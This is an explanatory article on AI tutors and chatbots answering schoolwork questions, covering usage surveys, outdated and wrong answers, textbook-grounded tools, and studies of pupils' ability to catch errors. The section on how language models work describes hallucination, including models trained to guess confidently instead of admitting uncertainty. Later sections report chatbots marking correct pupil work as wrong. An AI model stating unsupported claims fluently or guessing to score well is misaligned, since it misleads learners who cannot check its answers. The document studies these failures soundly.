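# AI question answering in schools: how accurate it must be, answering from textbooks, and the risk of outdated or wrong answers

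## What is AI question answering in schools, and in what ways can an answer be wrong?

In AI question answering in schools, a pupil asks a computer program a question about schoolwork and the program writes a reply. The pupil might ask for a fact or ask the program to check a half-finished maths problem. Nearly all such programs now run on large language models, AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of text and write answers piece by piece. The pupils are in K-12 education, from kindergarten to the end of secondary school, roughly ages 5 to 18.

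The example throughout is the question "Which country has the largest population?" The answer was China for decades, until India overtook it in April 2023. *KNOWSHIFTQA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI tools that answer from school textbooks, opens with this question. A model whose training text ends in 2022 answers China, while a pupil with an up-to-date geography textbook reads that it is India.

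### Three kinds of tool

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are the most familiar kind. Pupils find them on their own, often on their own phones, and their makers did not design them around any school's curriculum. The AI summaries that now sit above the results in search engines work in much the same way, though a pupil may not think of reading one as using AI. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13, a rule that many children ignore. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of American 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds have used a chatbot or an AI companion. (Those figures come from a survey of free time, not of schoolwork.)

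AI tutors are tools that companies build on language models specifically for learning, and schools often supply them. A well-known example is Khanmigo, from the education provider Khan Academy. Guhlin's *When AI Tutors Backfire* describes it as guiding pupils through a problem in conversation instead of just giving the answer, with dashboards where teachers can follow progress. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, associates tools made for learning with guided questions, hints and prompts about strategy. An AI tutor may well use the same model as a general chatbot, but the instructions given to the model and what the teacher can see are different.

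Finally, some tools answer only from approved course materials. A school or publisher loads a collection of texts (a corpus), such as the textbooks for a course, and the tool searches it for each question. This appeals to schools because it gives them control over content. Zheng and colleagues name consistency with the officially designated textbooks as a primary concern in school question answering. These tools overlap with AI tutors, since a tutor that gives hints can also take its facts from a textbook.

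### How many pupils use them

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has the most detailed figures on teenagers. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. They found that 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 23% had help with a little of their schoolwork, 21% with some of it, and 10% with all or most of it. The most common tasks were researching a topic and solving maths problems, each reported by about four in ten teenagers or more, and 35% had used a chatbot to edit something they had written.

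Pew's earlier figures were 13% in 2023 and 26% in 2024, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Those surveys asked only about ChatGPT, so the jump to 54% overstates the growth by an unknown amount. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), from the research institute RAND, gives a cleaner comparison over time. K-12 Dive reports from it that the share of middle-school pupils who used AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% between May and December 2025, and the share of high-school pupils from 49% to 63%. Only about one in three of these pupils reported a schoolwide rule on AI use for homework.

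Surveys from 2026 found even higher rates. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children's use of technology, reports a March survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. It found that 86% used AI and that 85% of those users had used it for schoolwork, or about 73% of all the children. The survey counted search summaries and writing assistants as AI, as well as chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of US teenagers use AI for schoolwork. That figure comes from a separate survey of 1,017 teenagers, which the research organisation NORC ran in April and May using a method described by Education Week (2026). Because the surveys were worded differently, it seems safest to say that between half and three quarters of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and that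 the share is rising.

The best figure from outside the United States comes from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. In the 2025 round, the OECD found that 46% of students in its member countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. This measure is stricter than Pew's, which counted anyone who had ever done so.

Most of this use happens on tools that no school selected, so a school that chooses an accurate tutor controls only some of the AI answers its pupils read. In the March survey, 67% of the children had used a general chatbot and 38% an AI learning tool such as Khanmigo. Asked which tool they used most often, 40% named ChatGPT, 24% one of Google's AI products, and about 4% an educational tool. Common Sense Media had no separate category for tools that answer only from course materials, so their share is unknown. Schools also have limited power to steer pupils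 from one kind of tool to another. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those switched to a personal device, according to Common Sense Media.

Of the teenagers who use AI, 63% use it to get answers to their schoolwork, and 25% hand those answers in as they are, so any errors go into the homework unchecked.

### How a language model produces an answer

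A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first piece of the reply. The program picks one, usually among the likeliest, adds it to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next. It repeats this until the reply is complete. In symbols, the probability that question q receives a reply made of the tokens w1, w2, w3 and so on is

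P(w1 | q) × P(w2 | q, w1) × P(w3 | q, w1, w2) × …

where the bar means "given". Truth enters this product only indirectly, through whatever made the true tokens more probable than the false ones.

Training sets the probabilities. Developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In later rounds they reward replies that people rate as helpful, or that pass an automatic check, such as matching the known solution to a maths problem. The model's trained-in knowledge is what it can state afterwards without looking anything up. Research papers call this parametric knowledge. Unlike a set of records, it does not attach a source and a date to each fact. An older model produces "China" because many sentences in its training text paired China with "most populous country".

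Developers have to stop collecting text at some date, called the cutoff, and once they release the model its internal numbers stay fixed until they train it again. A model whose text ends in 2022 contains nothing about April 2023. A model can also learn a change poorly if it happened shortly before the cutoff, because the text includes only a few months of writing from after the change and decades from before it. A model from 2026 should answer correctly about India, and many chatbots now search the web before they answer. But every model has a cutoff, and something will have changed since then. Pupils also don't always notice whether the chatbot searched the web for a particular question or relied on its training.

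Language models learn fluency from text more easily than they learn facts. Correct grammar and the tone of an encyclopedia recur in millions of documents, while the population of one small district in 1991 may appear in two. If a pupil asks for that figure, the model can still produce a number, because a number usually comes next in such a sentence, and the sentence will read as smoothly as one about the capital of France. A fluent statement that neither the facts nor the model's sources support is usually called a hallucination. Training can make the problem worse if developers give credit for right answers and none for "I don't know", because the model then scores better by guessing, as a student does in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

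Many children don't know this. When Common Sense Media asked 9- to 17-year-olds whether AI can tell true things from false ones, only 35% said no, which the pollsters counted as the correct answer. That answer is too simple, since current models can tell many true claims from false ones. But a child who thinks AI can always do this has little reason to check its answers, and only 51% of the children surveyed had heard from a school or teacher how to judge whether information from AI is accurate.

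The main alternative to relying on what the model learned in training is to look up a textbook first. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the tool searches the corpus for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The model then bases its answer on those passages, which is called grounding. It still writes token by token, however, and can depart from the passages.

### Five ways an answer can be wrong

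People who ask whether an AI tutor is accurate often have only plain falsehood in mind. In a classroom there are at least five separate failures, and the population question can produce all of them:

- The answer is false. The tool names the United States.
- The answer was once true but is outdated. The tool names China, which was right until April 2023.
- The answer is true but is not what the course teaches. The tool names India and explains its lead by population momentum (growth that continues because so many people are young), when the class has learned to explain it by birth and death rates and the test will ask for those.
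- The source it cites does not support the answer. The tool names India and refers the pupil to a textbook page that ranks countries by area.
- The answer is right about the subject but wrong about the pupil's own work. The pupil has written "India", and the tool marks this as a mistake before explaining that the correct answer is India.

These errors are worth keeping apart because they have different causes, and a check that catches one can miss another. Almost any atlas would show a pupil that "the United States" is wrong, but an atlas from 2021 would confirm the outdated answer, "China". That answer is also not a hallucination in the usual sense, because many reliable sources once supported it.

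An answer can be factually correct but differ from what the course teaches, which can lose the pupil marks or introduce an idea the class isn't prepared for. Zheng and colleagues say textbooks and models diverge because facts change over time, teaching approaches change, and content varies by region and culture. Only a change in facts makes either the textbook or the model out of date. When the difference comes from teaching approach, region or culture, both may be right, but the pupil still needs the version the course uses.

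A bad citation is easy to overlook when the answer is true, but it matters because pupils and teachers need the citation to check the answer. If the correct answer "India" cites a page about land area, the pupil may decide that the answer was wrong, or may stop opening citations altogether, which seems worse.

A tool can also make mistakes about the pupil's own work, and a textbook does little to prevent these. The book may contain the right answer, but the tool has to work out from the pupil's text where the reasoning went wrong. A tool that answers factual geography questions accurately could still misjudge a geography essay, and a test made up only of factual questions would not reveal this.

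### Faithful answers and correct answers

For tools that look up a textbook, accuracy splits into two properties. A faithful answer is one that the retrieved passage supports, whether or not the passage is true. A correct answer is one that is true, whether or not the passage supports it. With two editions of a geography textbook, one current and one from 2021, the population question gives all four combinations:

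| Retrieved passage | Tool's answer | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current edition: India overtook China in April 2023 | India | Yes | Yes |
| Current edition: India overtook China in April 2023 | China | No | No |
| 2021 edition: China has the largest population | China | Yes | No |
| 2021 edition: China has the largest population | India | No | Yes |

Textbook lookup is supposed to prevent the tool from answering "China" when it has the current edition. In that case, the model was given the right passage but still gave the answer it had learned in training. With the 2021 edition, a tool that follows the book as its designers intended teaches the pupil something untrue, and the pupil learns the truth only if the tool departs from the approved book. It is not obvious which a school should prefer, particularly if the exam follows the old edition.

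Faithfulness is generally easier to test than correctness. A checker only has to compare the answer with the passage, and doesn't need to know the subject. Checking correctness requires an independent, up-to-date source. A supplier who promises that a tool answers only from the approved textbook is promising faithfulness. Even if the supplier keeps that promise, the tool's answers can be wrong where the textbook is wrong.

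Zheng and colleagues relied on this distinction when they built their test. They took passages from open textbooks and replaced true facts with plausible false ones, adjusting the surrounding text to match. In one passage, they changed the light that night-vision goggles detect from infrared to ultraviolet. A model scores a point for answering "ultraviolet" but not for the true answer, "infrared". This is a sensible way to find out whether a model follows its textbook when the two conflict. A high score is not evidence that the answers are true, and Zheng and colleagues warn against using the questions to measure factual accuracy.

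## What happens when students are given wrong answers?

The case for requiring school tools to be more accurate than tools for experts starts with the difficulty learners have in spotting mistakes. A geographer who asks a chatbot which country has the largest population and reads "China" will notice the error, but a pupil usually asks because they don't know the answer, so they can't check it against their own knowledge. Two other claims usually go with this one. School subjects are cumulative, so a pupil who learns something false in October may build on it in March. Pupils may also believe a tool's answers because their school gave them the tool.

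The evidence that learners miss errors is fairly good, although the best of it comes from studies of adults. Much less is known about whether the errors last, and claims about the effect of a school's approval are mostly guesses.

### Can learners tell when an answer is wrong?

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. They put it in a learning environment like that of an online course. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners, not schoolchildren. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university, participants worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot as they saw fit, with an online textbook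 and search engines at hand. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and participants could earn a small bonus for reporting one.

On average, participants had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

These were good conditions for catching mistakes, because the button and the bonus gave participants reason to look for them. A pupil doing homework has neither. Some participants may still have noticed an error without reporting it. Li and colleagues also describe the setting as quasi-experimental, which generally means that people were not assigned to groups purely at random, so some of the gap in scores could reflect differences between the groups. That seems unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more. A more serious limit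 is that people solved the practice problems with the chatbot beside them, so a low score may mean that someone copied a wrong answer without coming to believe it.

The researchers planted the errors, so the 15% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots make mistakes, and better models don't make it obsolete. Newer chatbots will make fewer mistakes, but a learner who encounters a mistake is in much the same position as the learners in the study.

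Stevens News reports that participants missed errors for two main reasons. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which fails when that knowledge is missing or wrong. Others, especially those new to a topic, assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Participants who trusted the chatbot less more often reported its errors correctly.

People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. Scores fell furthest among women and among participants who knew less statistics to begin with. The result for prior knowledge is what we would expect from the argument about novices. It is a little odd that the account links low prior knowledge to lower scores but not to missed reports. Perhaps people who knew some statistics ignored the bad advice and solved the problem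 themselves without reporting it. The account doesn't explain the result among women. Li suggests that teachers keep such chatbots away from pupils who are meeting a concept for the first time and bring them in later, for instance when the class is revising for a test.

Other studies also suggest that students' ability to spot wrong answers depends on what they already know. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), a university study, found that students could judge ChatGPT's answers adequately within the limits of their own knowledge. Beyond those limits, they struggled to tell a complete answer from one that contained nothing false but missed the point of the question. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) similarly concludes from students' own accounts that they catch obvious errors in familiar material and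 miss subtle ones in unfamiliar subjects. It also warns that students mostly describe invented references and facts because those are easy to verify, so their reports are a poor guide to which errors are most common.

The closest school-age evidence comes from the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, offered first-round entrants a voluntary training tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Students typed in an approach to a physics problem, received a short comment, revised the approach and received a second comment. To keep the model accurate, the researchers gave it a list of the concepts, formulas and steps that a good solution to each problem should contain.

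Two raters checked the tool's feedback in 64 cases, from 38 students, and found errors in 13 cases, ranging from slips in calculation to wrong physics. Only two students mentioned an error in their written comments. At least one of them was defending their own correct approach, which the tool had marked as wrong because the student had set up the axes in an unusual way. Students who are sure of their own solution can check the feedback against it, but struggling students have no such check. Comments were optional, so others may have noticed errors without mentioning them. However, these students were volunteers in a physics competition, so they were probably better than most pupils at spotting bad physics.

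Maus and colleagues also asked students to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the feedback appeared factually correct. On the one problem that most students had tried, the 27 students who had received correct feedback rated it 4.3 on average, and the 9 who had received incorrect feedback rated it 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

The nine students given wrong feedback rated it highly, but the study is too small to show that students rated right and wrong feedback alike. With only nine people in that group, its average could easily have been half a point higher or lower by chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the true difference anywhere between about one point in favour of the correct feedback and half a point in favour of the incorrect. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a study of this size would detect it only about one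 time in eight. Maus and colleagues say the result may reflect too little statistical power.

### Obvious errors and silent errors

Some wrong answers are much easier to notice than others. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) examined this in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, using a mock exam for a first-year statistics course at the University of Munich. Seventy students took the exam online, and GPT-4 commented on each answer, using correct solutions from the lecturers. The researchers read all 2,389 comments and found errors in 167, or 7%.

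GPT-4's errors in marking exam answers can be obvious or silent, and the two kinds are likely to affect students differently. Obvious errors mostly frustrate or distract. In ten cases a student correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income goes with 0.3021 euros more spending on holidays, and GPT-4 marked this wrong on the grounds that the answer was 30 cents. In a question about dog and cat owners, it brought up birds and fish. Silent errors are convincing explanations of something false. One exam question used a yes-or-no variable for whether a household had any children, but in 30 comments GPT-4 explained the regression result as if the variable were the number of children. A student who was unsure how to interpret the result would have no obvious reason to doubt this explanation.

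*Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024) describes a high-school example in which ChatGPT gave an equation for the speed of sound with the right form but the wrong units for the gas constant. A pupil who checked the equation against a textbook would find that it matched.

Which of the two kinds an error belongs to depends on the student. A confident student dismisses the 30 cents, while a student who was already unsure may conclude that their correct answer was wrong. Herklotz and colleagues make this point, but they classified the errors by their own judgement and did not test which ones students noticed. Of the students who answered an end-of-course survey, 93% found the feedback useful. This is compatible with a 7% error rate, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to find errors.

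Of the 167 faulty comments, 137 were also on answers that students had got wrong, where an error could do the most harm because the student most needed a correct explanation. About 11% of the comments on wrong answers contained an error, roughly four times the rate for right answers, which was under 3%.

### How schoolchildren judge chatbot answers

There is more evidence on children's trust than on how many errors they catch. In *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 worked on six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model. They had to rate how useful each reply was, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. The pupils failed to detect vague explanations and often stopped without asking a follow-up question. Oudeyer (2025), one of the researchers, gives the success rate on the tasks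 as 51%, although pupils could use the chatbot as much as they liked. The study did not measure whether pupils would have caught false answers as opposed to vague ones.

Ability seems to be only part of the problem. The researchers gave pupils a suggested question for each task and asked them to judge it before starting. Some suggestions were good and others were deliberately poor. When pupils judged a suggestion to be poor, they still used it 76% of the time, presumably because writing a better question takes effort.

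How an answer is presented seems to matter a lot to children. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) describes earlier work in which middle-school pupils found an inaccurate reply from ChatGPT convincing because it was clearly organised. In another case, children trusted a wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical. Children can check multiplication, so here too the problem may have been that they did not decide to check the answer.

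When pupils notice a wrong answer, they don't always blame the chatbot. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), many Chinese middle-school pupils blamed wrong answers on how they had used the tool, and reworded their questions. This is sometimes sensible, but a pupil who keeps rewording a question until the reply looks right needs to be able to recognise a correct answer. In *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP* (2026), a study of computer science lessons, only one student mentioned distrusting ChatGPT, after seeing it hallucinate.

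Age may change what children look for in a chatbot. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. The learners set how certain their chatbot sounded on a scale from 1 to 3. Elementary pupils chose 2.7 on average, middle-school pupils 2.6 and high-school students 2.3. The high-school students also made their chatbots more open about their limits. A few middle-school pupils built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose, and one called such a chatbot trustworthy because it did what it was meant to do. The age differences are tentative because there were only 17 high-school chatbots and the three age groups attended quite different workshops.

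Children can be wary of inaccurate machines. Ozturk and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even very young children preferred reliable computers to unreliable ones, and in which schoolchildren were more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults were. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) gave 63 pupils at an American school a chatbot about astronomy, shoes and dinosaurs. Most trusted it, but some first tested it with questions to which they already knew the answers. This test works less well on a language model than on a person, because a model can be right about *Tyrannosaurus* and still produce a false answer about a dinosaur the child has never heard of.

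### Do wrong answers carry over into later work?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest relevant school trial, held in Turkey in the autumn of 2023 with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in grades 9 to 11. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

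The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their textbook and notes. The second had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with extra instructions.

| Practice with | Change in practice score, compared with textbook and notes | Change in exam score, compared with textbook and notes |
|---|---|---|
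| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The pupils with GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower on the exam than the textbook group, which averaged 32 out of 100, but they did not think they had learned less.

There are two obvious explanations for this loss. The chatbot's mistakes may have misled pupils, or pupils may have leaned on it and skipped the thinking that practice is for. The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, noted that the errors may have contributed. There were certainly plenty of them. In the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers describe putting the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", to GPT Base ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time. In 42% of replies the method was wrong, and in 8% the method was right but the arithmetic was not. (Current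 models do far better on school maths.)

To separate the two explanations, Bastani and colleagues used the variation in how often GPT Base made mistakes on different problems. If its mistakes misled pupils, those pupils should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong. During practice, the GPT Base group's score on a problem fell by about 45 points out of 100 if the chatbot always used a wrong method on it rather than never. On the matching exam problems, the estimated drop was only 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that relying on the chatbot was the main cause of the harm.

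I would put less weight on the word "main" than on the finding that pupils copied.

There is strong evidence that pupils copied answers. Pupils can usually check arithmetic, yet arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, and most GPT Base conversations included a request for the answer. The evidence that errors did no harm is weaker. The estimated exam loss from wrong methods was 3 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of 5. The estimated loss from arithmetic mistakes was 10 points, which was borderline significant. Multiplying each estimate by how often that kind of mistake occurred attributes about 2 points of the 5.4-point exam loss to errors and the rest to other causes, such as relying on the tool. All of these estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with errors having caused some of the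 loss.

Copying may also explain why the errors did so little harm. A pupil who copies a solution without reading it learns no method from it, right or wrong. A pupil who reads the explanation and tries to understand it could be more likely to be misled by a silent error, but the trial did not test this.

GPT Tutor's result also needs careful interpretation, because the tutor had little to solve itself and so rarely made mistakes. The model had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. The instructions also contained one or more correct solutions to each problem, written by teachers at the school, with common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. For one problem, finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, they included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, the four steps leading to it, and a warning that pupils might take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

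GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in having both hints and solutions, and no group had just one of the two. Summaries of the trial tend to mention only the hints. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), for example, credits "hint-based guardrails" with removing the loss. That may be right, but the trial can't show that a tutor that gives hints is safe when it has to work out the answers itself, as it must whenever a pupil asks something the teachers did not prepare for.

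The exam also came at the end of the same session, so the trial did not test what pupils believed a month later. Maus and colleagues did not measure learning, and Herklotz and colleagues analysed the feedback but not what students did next. No More Marking, a British assessment organisation, points out that in a study of an AI tutor, a human supervisor edited out the tutor's errors, so the results don't include their effect. It adds that it is unknown how such errors would affect a student's understanding over time.

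The claim that later lessons build on an error therefore rests mostly on how school subjects are organised. In eight comments on the Munich exam, for example, GPT-4 confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as school grades), with nominal ones, whose categories have none (such as eye colour). A student who accepts this will later rule out statistics that depend on ranking, and will not know why their answers are wrong. But later lessons can also correct an error. A pupil who learns that China has the largest population will probably hear sooner or later that India has overtaken it. Errors are presumably most likely to last when they concern ideas that the course keeps using without explaining them again.

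### Does a school's approval make pupils less careful?

There is indirect evidence that anything that raises students' trust in a chatbot could plausibly reduce how much they check its answers. In Li and colleagues' study, people who trusted the chatbot more were worse at reporting its errors. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which children's trust in voice assistants shifted most when they learned where the assistants got their information. Herklotz and colleagues suggest that students are probably not used to receiving false information in a classroom, though they did not measure this.

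None of these studies compared pupils who believed their school had approved a tool with pupils who found the same tool on their own, though such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Approval may make little difference to pupils' trust, since they already trust general chatbots that no school has endorsed. But a school that tells pupils to use a tool has taken on some of the duty to check it, whether or not its approval makes them trust the tool more.

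### Teachers and textbooks also make mistakes

Schools don't expect teachers to make no errors, so it would be unfair to expect that of a chatbot. It is fairer to compare the chatbot with whatever the pupil would otherwise have used. Herklotz and colleagues argue that in a Munich lecture course of about 300 students, the realistic alternative is no individual feedback, and that many students would accept a 7% error rate to get some. A school class is smaller and has a teacher in the room, but a pupil doing homework in the evening may also have no other source of feedback.

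However, teachers' and chatbots' mistakes come to light in different ways. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025), which concerns computer science courses, notes that teaching staff also make errors but can go back and verify what they said or ask a colleague. This difference has narrowed because many chatbots can now search the web before they reply. But a teacher who later realises that an explanation was wrong can tell the whole class, whereas a chatbot does not normally return to a finished conversation to correct it.

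A textbook's mistake is the same in every copy, so one reader who notices it can alert everyone else. Chatbot errors often reach only a few students. In the Munich exam, half of the 38 questions produced between one and five faulty comments each, among up to 70 students. If three of 70 comments on a question are wrong, a lecturer who reads five of the 70 has only about a one in five chance of seeing a faulty one. But two other questions produced more than 30 faulty comments each, which a quick check would have exposed.

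Another objection is that finding a mistake can help a student learn. Herklotz and colleagues accept that a student who confidently notices an error, and spends longer on the question as a result, may understand the material better. Teachers sometimes write a wrong solution on the board for this reason. But the benefit depends on noticing the error, and Li's participants reported only about 15% of errors even when paid to look for them. A teacher who sets a find-the-mistake exercise also tells the class that there is a mistake and explains it at the end, whereas a pupil who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot receives neither the warning nor the explanation.

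Researchers have begun to test ways of narrowing this gap. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, had a chatbot always express uncertainty. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, taught middle-school pupils to question a chatbot's answers.

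## How often are AI tutors wrong, and how accurate do they need to be?

Published error rates for AI tutors range from about one message in 700 to nearly nine replies in ten. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted and what the tool had to do, and a good deal from the underlying model. A school needs to know all three before it can make much use of a supplier's claim that its tutor is "99.9% accurate".

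### What an error rate counts

Suppose an AI tutor has 20 conversations, in each of which the pupil asks two questions and the tutor sends ten messages. If one of the tutor's 200 messages is wrong, its error rate is 0.5% per message, 2.5% per question and 5% per conversation. A supplier will naturally prefer to quote the rate per message because it is the lowest.

The error rate per message also depends on how chatty the tutor is. Many of a tutor's messages, such as "Good, what would you try next?", contain no claim that could be false. A tutor that sends many of these has a lower error rate than a terse one that makes the same number of mistakes.

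For a pupil, what matters is how errors add up over weeks of use. If each answer has a probability p of being wrong, and one error doesn't make another more likely, then the probability that n answers are all right is (1 − p)^n. The probability of meeting at least one wrong answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A pupil who asks 20 questions a week of a tool that is right 99% of the time will get at least one wrong answer roughly one week in five or six (a probability of about 18%). Over 100 questions, the probability rises to 63%.

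Real errors are not independent, though. In the Munich statistics exam, many of the faulty comments were on two questions. When errors cluster on particular topics, fewer pupils see a wrong answer, but those who do tend to see several. The average number of wrong answers per pupil is n × p whether or not errors cluster, so it is the safer figure to plan with.

### The LearnLM trial in UK schools

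The figure of one message in 700 comes from a trial that the LearnLM Team and Eedi ran in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025 (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). The 165 pupils were 13 to 15 years old. LearnLM is a Google model with extra training for teaching, and Eedi is a company whose maths platform many UK schools use in lessons.

Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and received help if they got the first question of a unit wrong. The platform had randomly assigned some pupils to receive a pre-written hint about that particular mistake and the others to chat online with a tutor. Within the chat group, it also randomly assigned each session to a human tutor or to LearnLM. Seventeen expert tutors read every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it, and could approve it, edit it or write a new one.

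LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 74.4% of them as written and changed the other 926. After the trial, they reviewed those changes and found nothing harmful and five factual errors, which is 0.14% of all the drafts (95% interval roughly 0.05% to 0.32%).

Most of the changes had nothing to do with facts. About 44% adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because the pupil was losing patience with being questioned, and about 20% adjusted the tone. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to explain it. So the share of messages with a known factual error, 0.14%, is much smaller than the share an experienced teacher would not have sent.

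This is a very good result, but there are several reasons to expect a higher rate from a tutor working alone.

Five errors is probably a minimum, because the tutors looked for errors only among the drafts they had changed. Any mistake in the 2,691 drafts they approved would not have been counted. The tutors were experienced and the maths was not hard, so they presumably caught most errors. But they were also busy: 82% of them named supporting several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. If they missed as many errors as they caught, the true error rate was 0.28%.

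For each session, LearnLM also received the full question, the pupil's wrong answer and explanations of the misconception behind it, so it did not have to diagnose the mistake from scratch. Nor were pupils asking about any topic they liked. Eedi calls it a "constrained AI tutor" in its account of the trial. LearnLM was instructed to guide pupils with questions, and a question like "What made you think that was the answer?" can't be factually wrong. A tutor that explains more has more chances to make errors in each message.

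Supervision may also have lowered the error rate, because when a tutor corrected a draft, the next draft followed on from the corrected version. In an unsupervised chat, a false statement stays in the conversation, and the model's later replies may build on it.

Finally, the figure covers only school maths, in which most questions have one answer that doesn't change from year to year, so the trial could not have produced an outdated answer like "China has the largest population". The figure is also little guide to accuracy in history or literature. No More Marking, which works on the assessment of writing, reports that it can't get language models to reliably produce specific questions about the errors in a pupil's own essay. It has settled for less specific advice on content, where a model is less likely to go wrong, and ready-made multiple-choice questions on technique.

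### The same task with different models

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, had several models write a tutor's next reply to a student working on a maths problem. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether 1,000 replies from each model were factually correct. The pass rate was 96.2% for GPT-5's own replies, 50.2% for SocraticLM, an open model trained for tutoring, and 38.1% for GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Qwen3-4B, a small open model with no training as a tutor, scored lowest at 11.7%.

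The test was strict, because a reply also failed if it misreported what the student had written or contained irrelevant information. GPT-5 marked its own replies, which Petukhova and colleagues accept may have favoured it, but such bias is unlikely to explain the gap between 96% and 12%. The "students" were mostly language models too, because the dialogues came from collections in which a model had played the student or written the solution.

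Weaker models did worst when the student's solution was wrong, which is when the student most needed help. GPT-4.1-nano's replies were factually correct 59% of the time when the solution was right, but only 16% of the time when it was wrong. GPT-5's replies were correct 95% of the time when the solution was right and 97% when it was wrong. GPT-4's comments on the Munich exam were also less accurate when the student's answer was wrong.

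When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on tutoring dialogues, 43% of its replies were factually correct. This rose to 56% when they also told it whether the student's answer was right, which fits the idea that LearnLM's error rate was low partly because it received explanations. SocraticLM's result supports the point about questions, because Petukhova and colleagues think it avoided some errors by asking generic questions instead of engaging with the student's misconception.

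An error rate applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. If the supplier switches to a cheaper model, the school can no longer rely on the old figure, even though the tool's name and screen look the same to pupils.

### Noticing a mistake and finding it

An AI tutor can misjudge a pupil's work without saying anything false. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this on four commercial models in July 2026. Each model wrote the tutor's next reply in maths conversations that typically ended with a student's mistake or confusion. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed on each of four measures.

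| Model | Recognises that there is a mistake | Shows where it is | Gives useful guidance | Makes the next step clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 78 | 90 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 77.5 | 90.5 | 54 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | 98 | 75.5 | 90 | 59.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.5 | 72.5 | 85.5 | 46.5 |

All four models recognised that something was wrong much more often than they showed where. The scores in the first column partly reflect the test's design. Nearly every conversation ended in a mistake or confusion, so a program that always replied "Not quite" would have scored close to 100% in that column. The test could not measure how often a model marks a correct answer wrong, as GPT-4 sometimes did in Munich.

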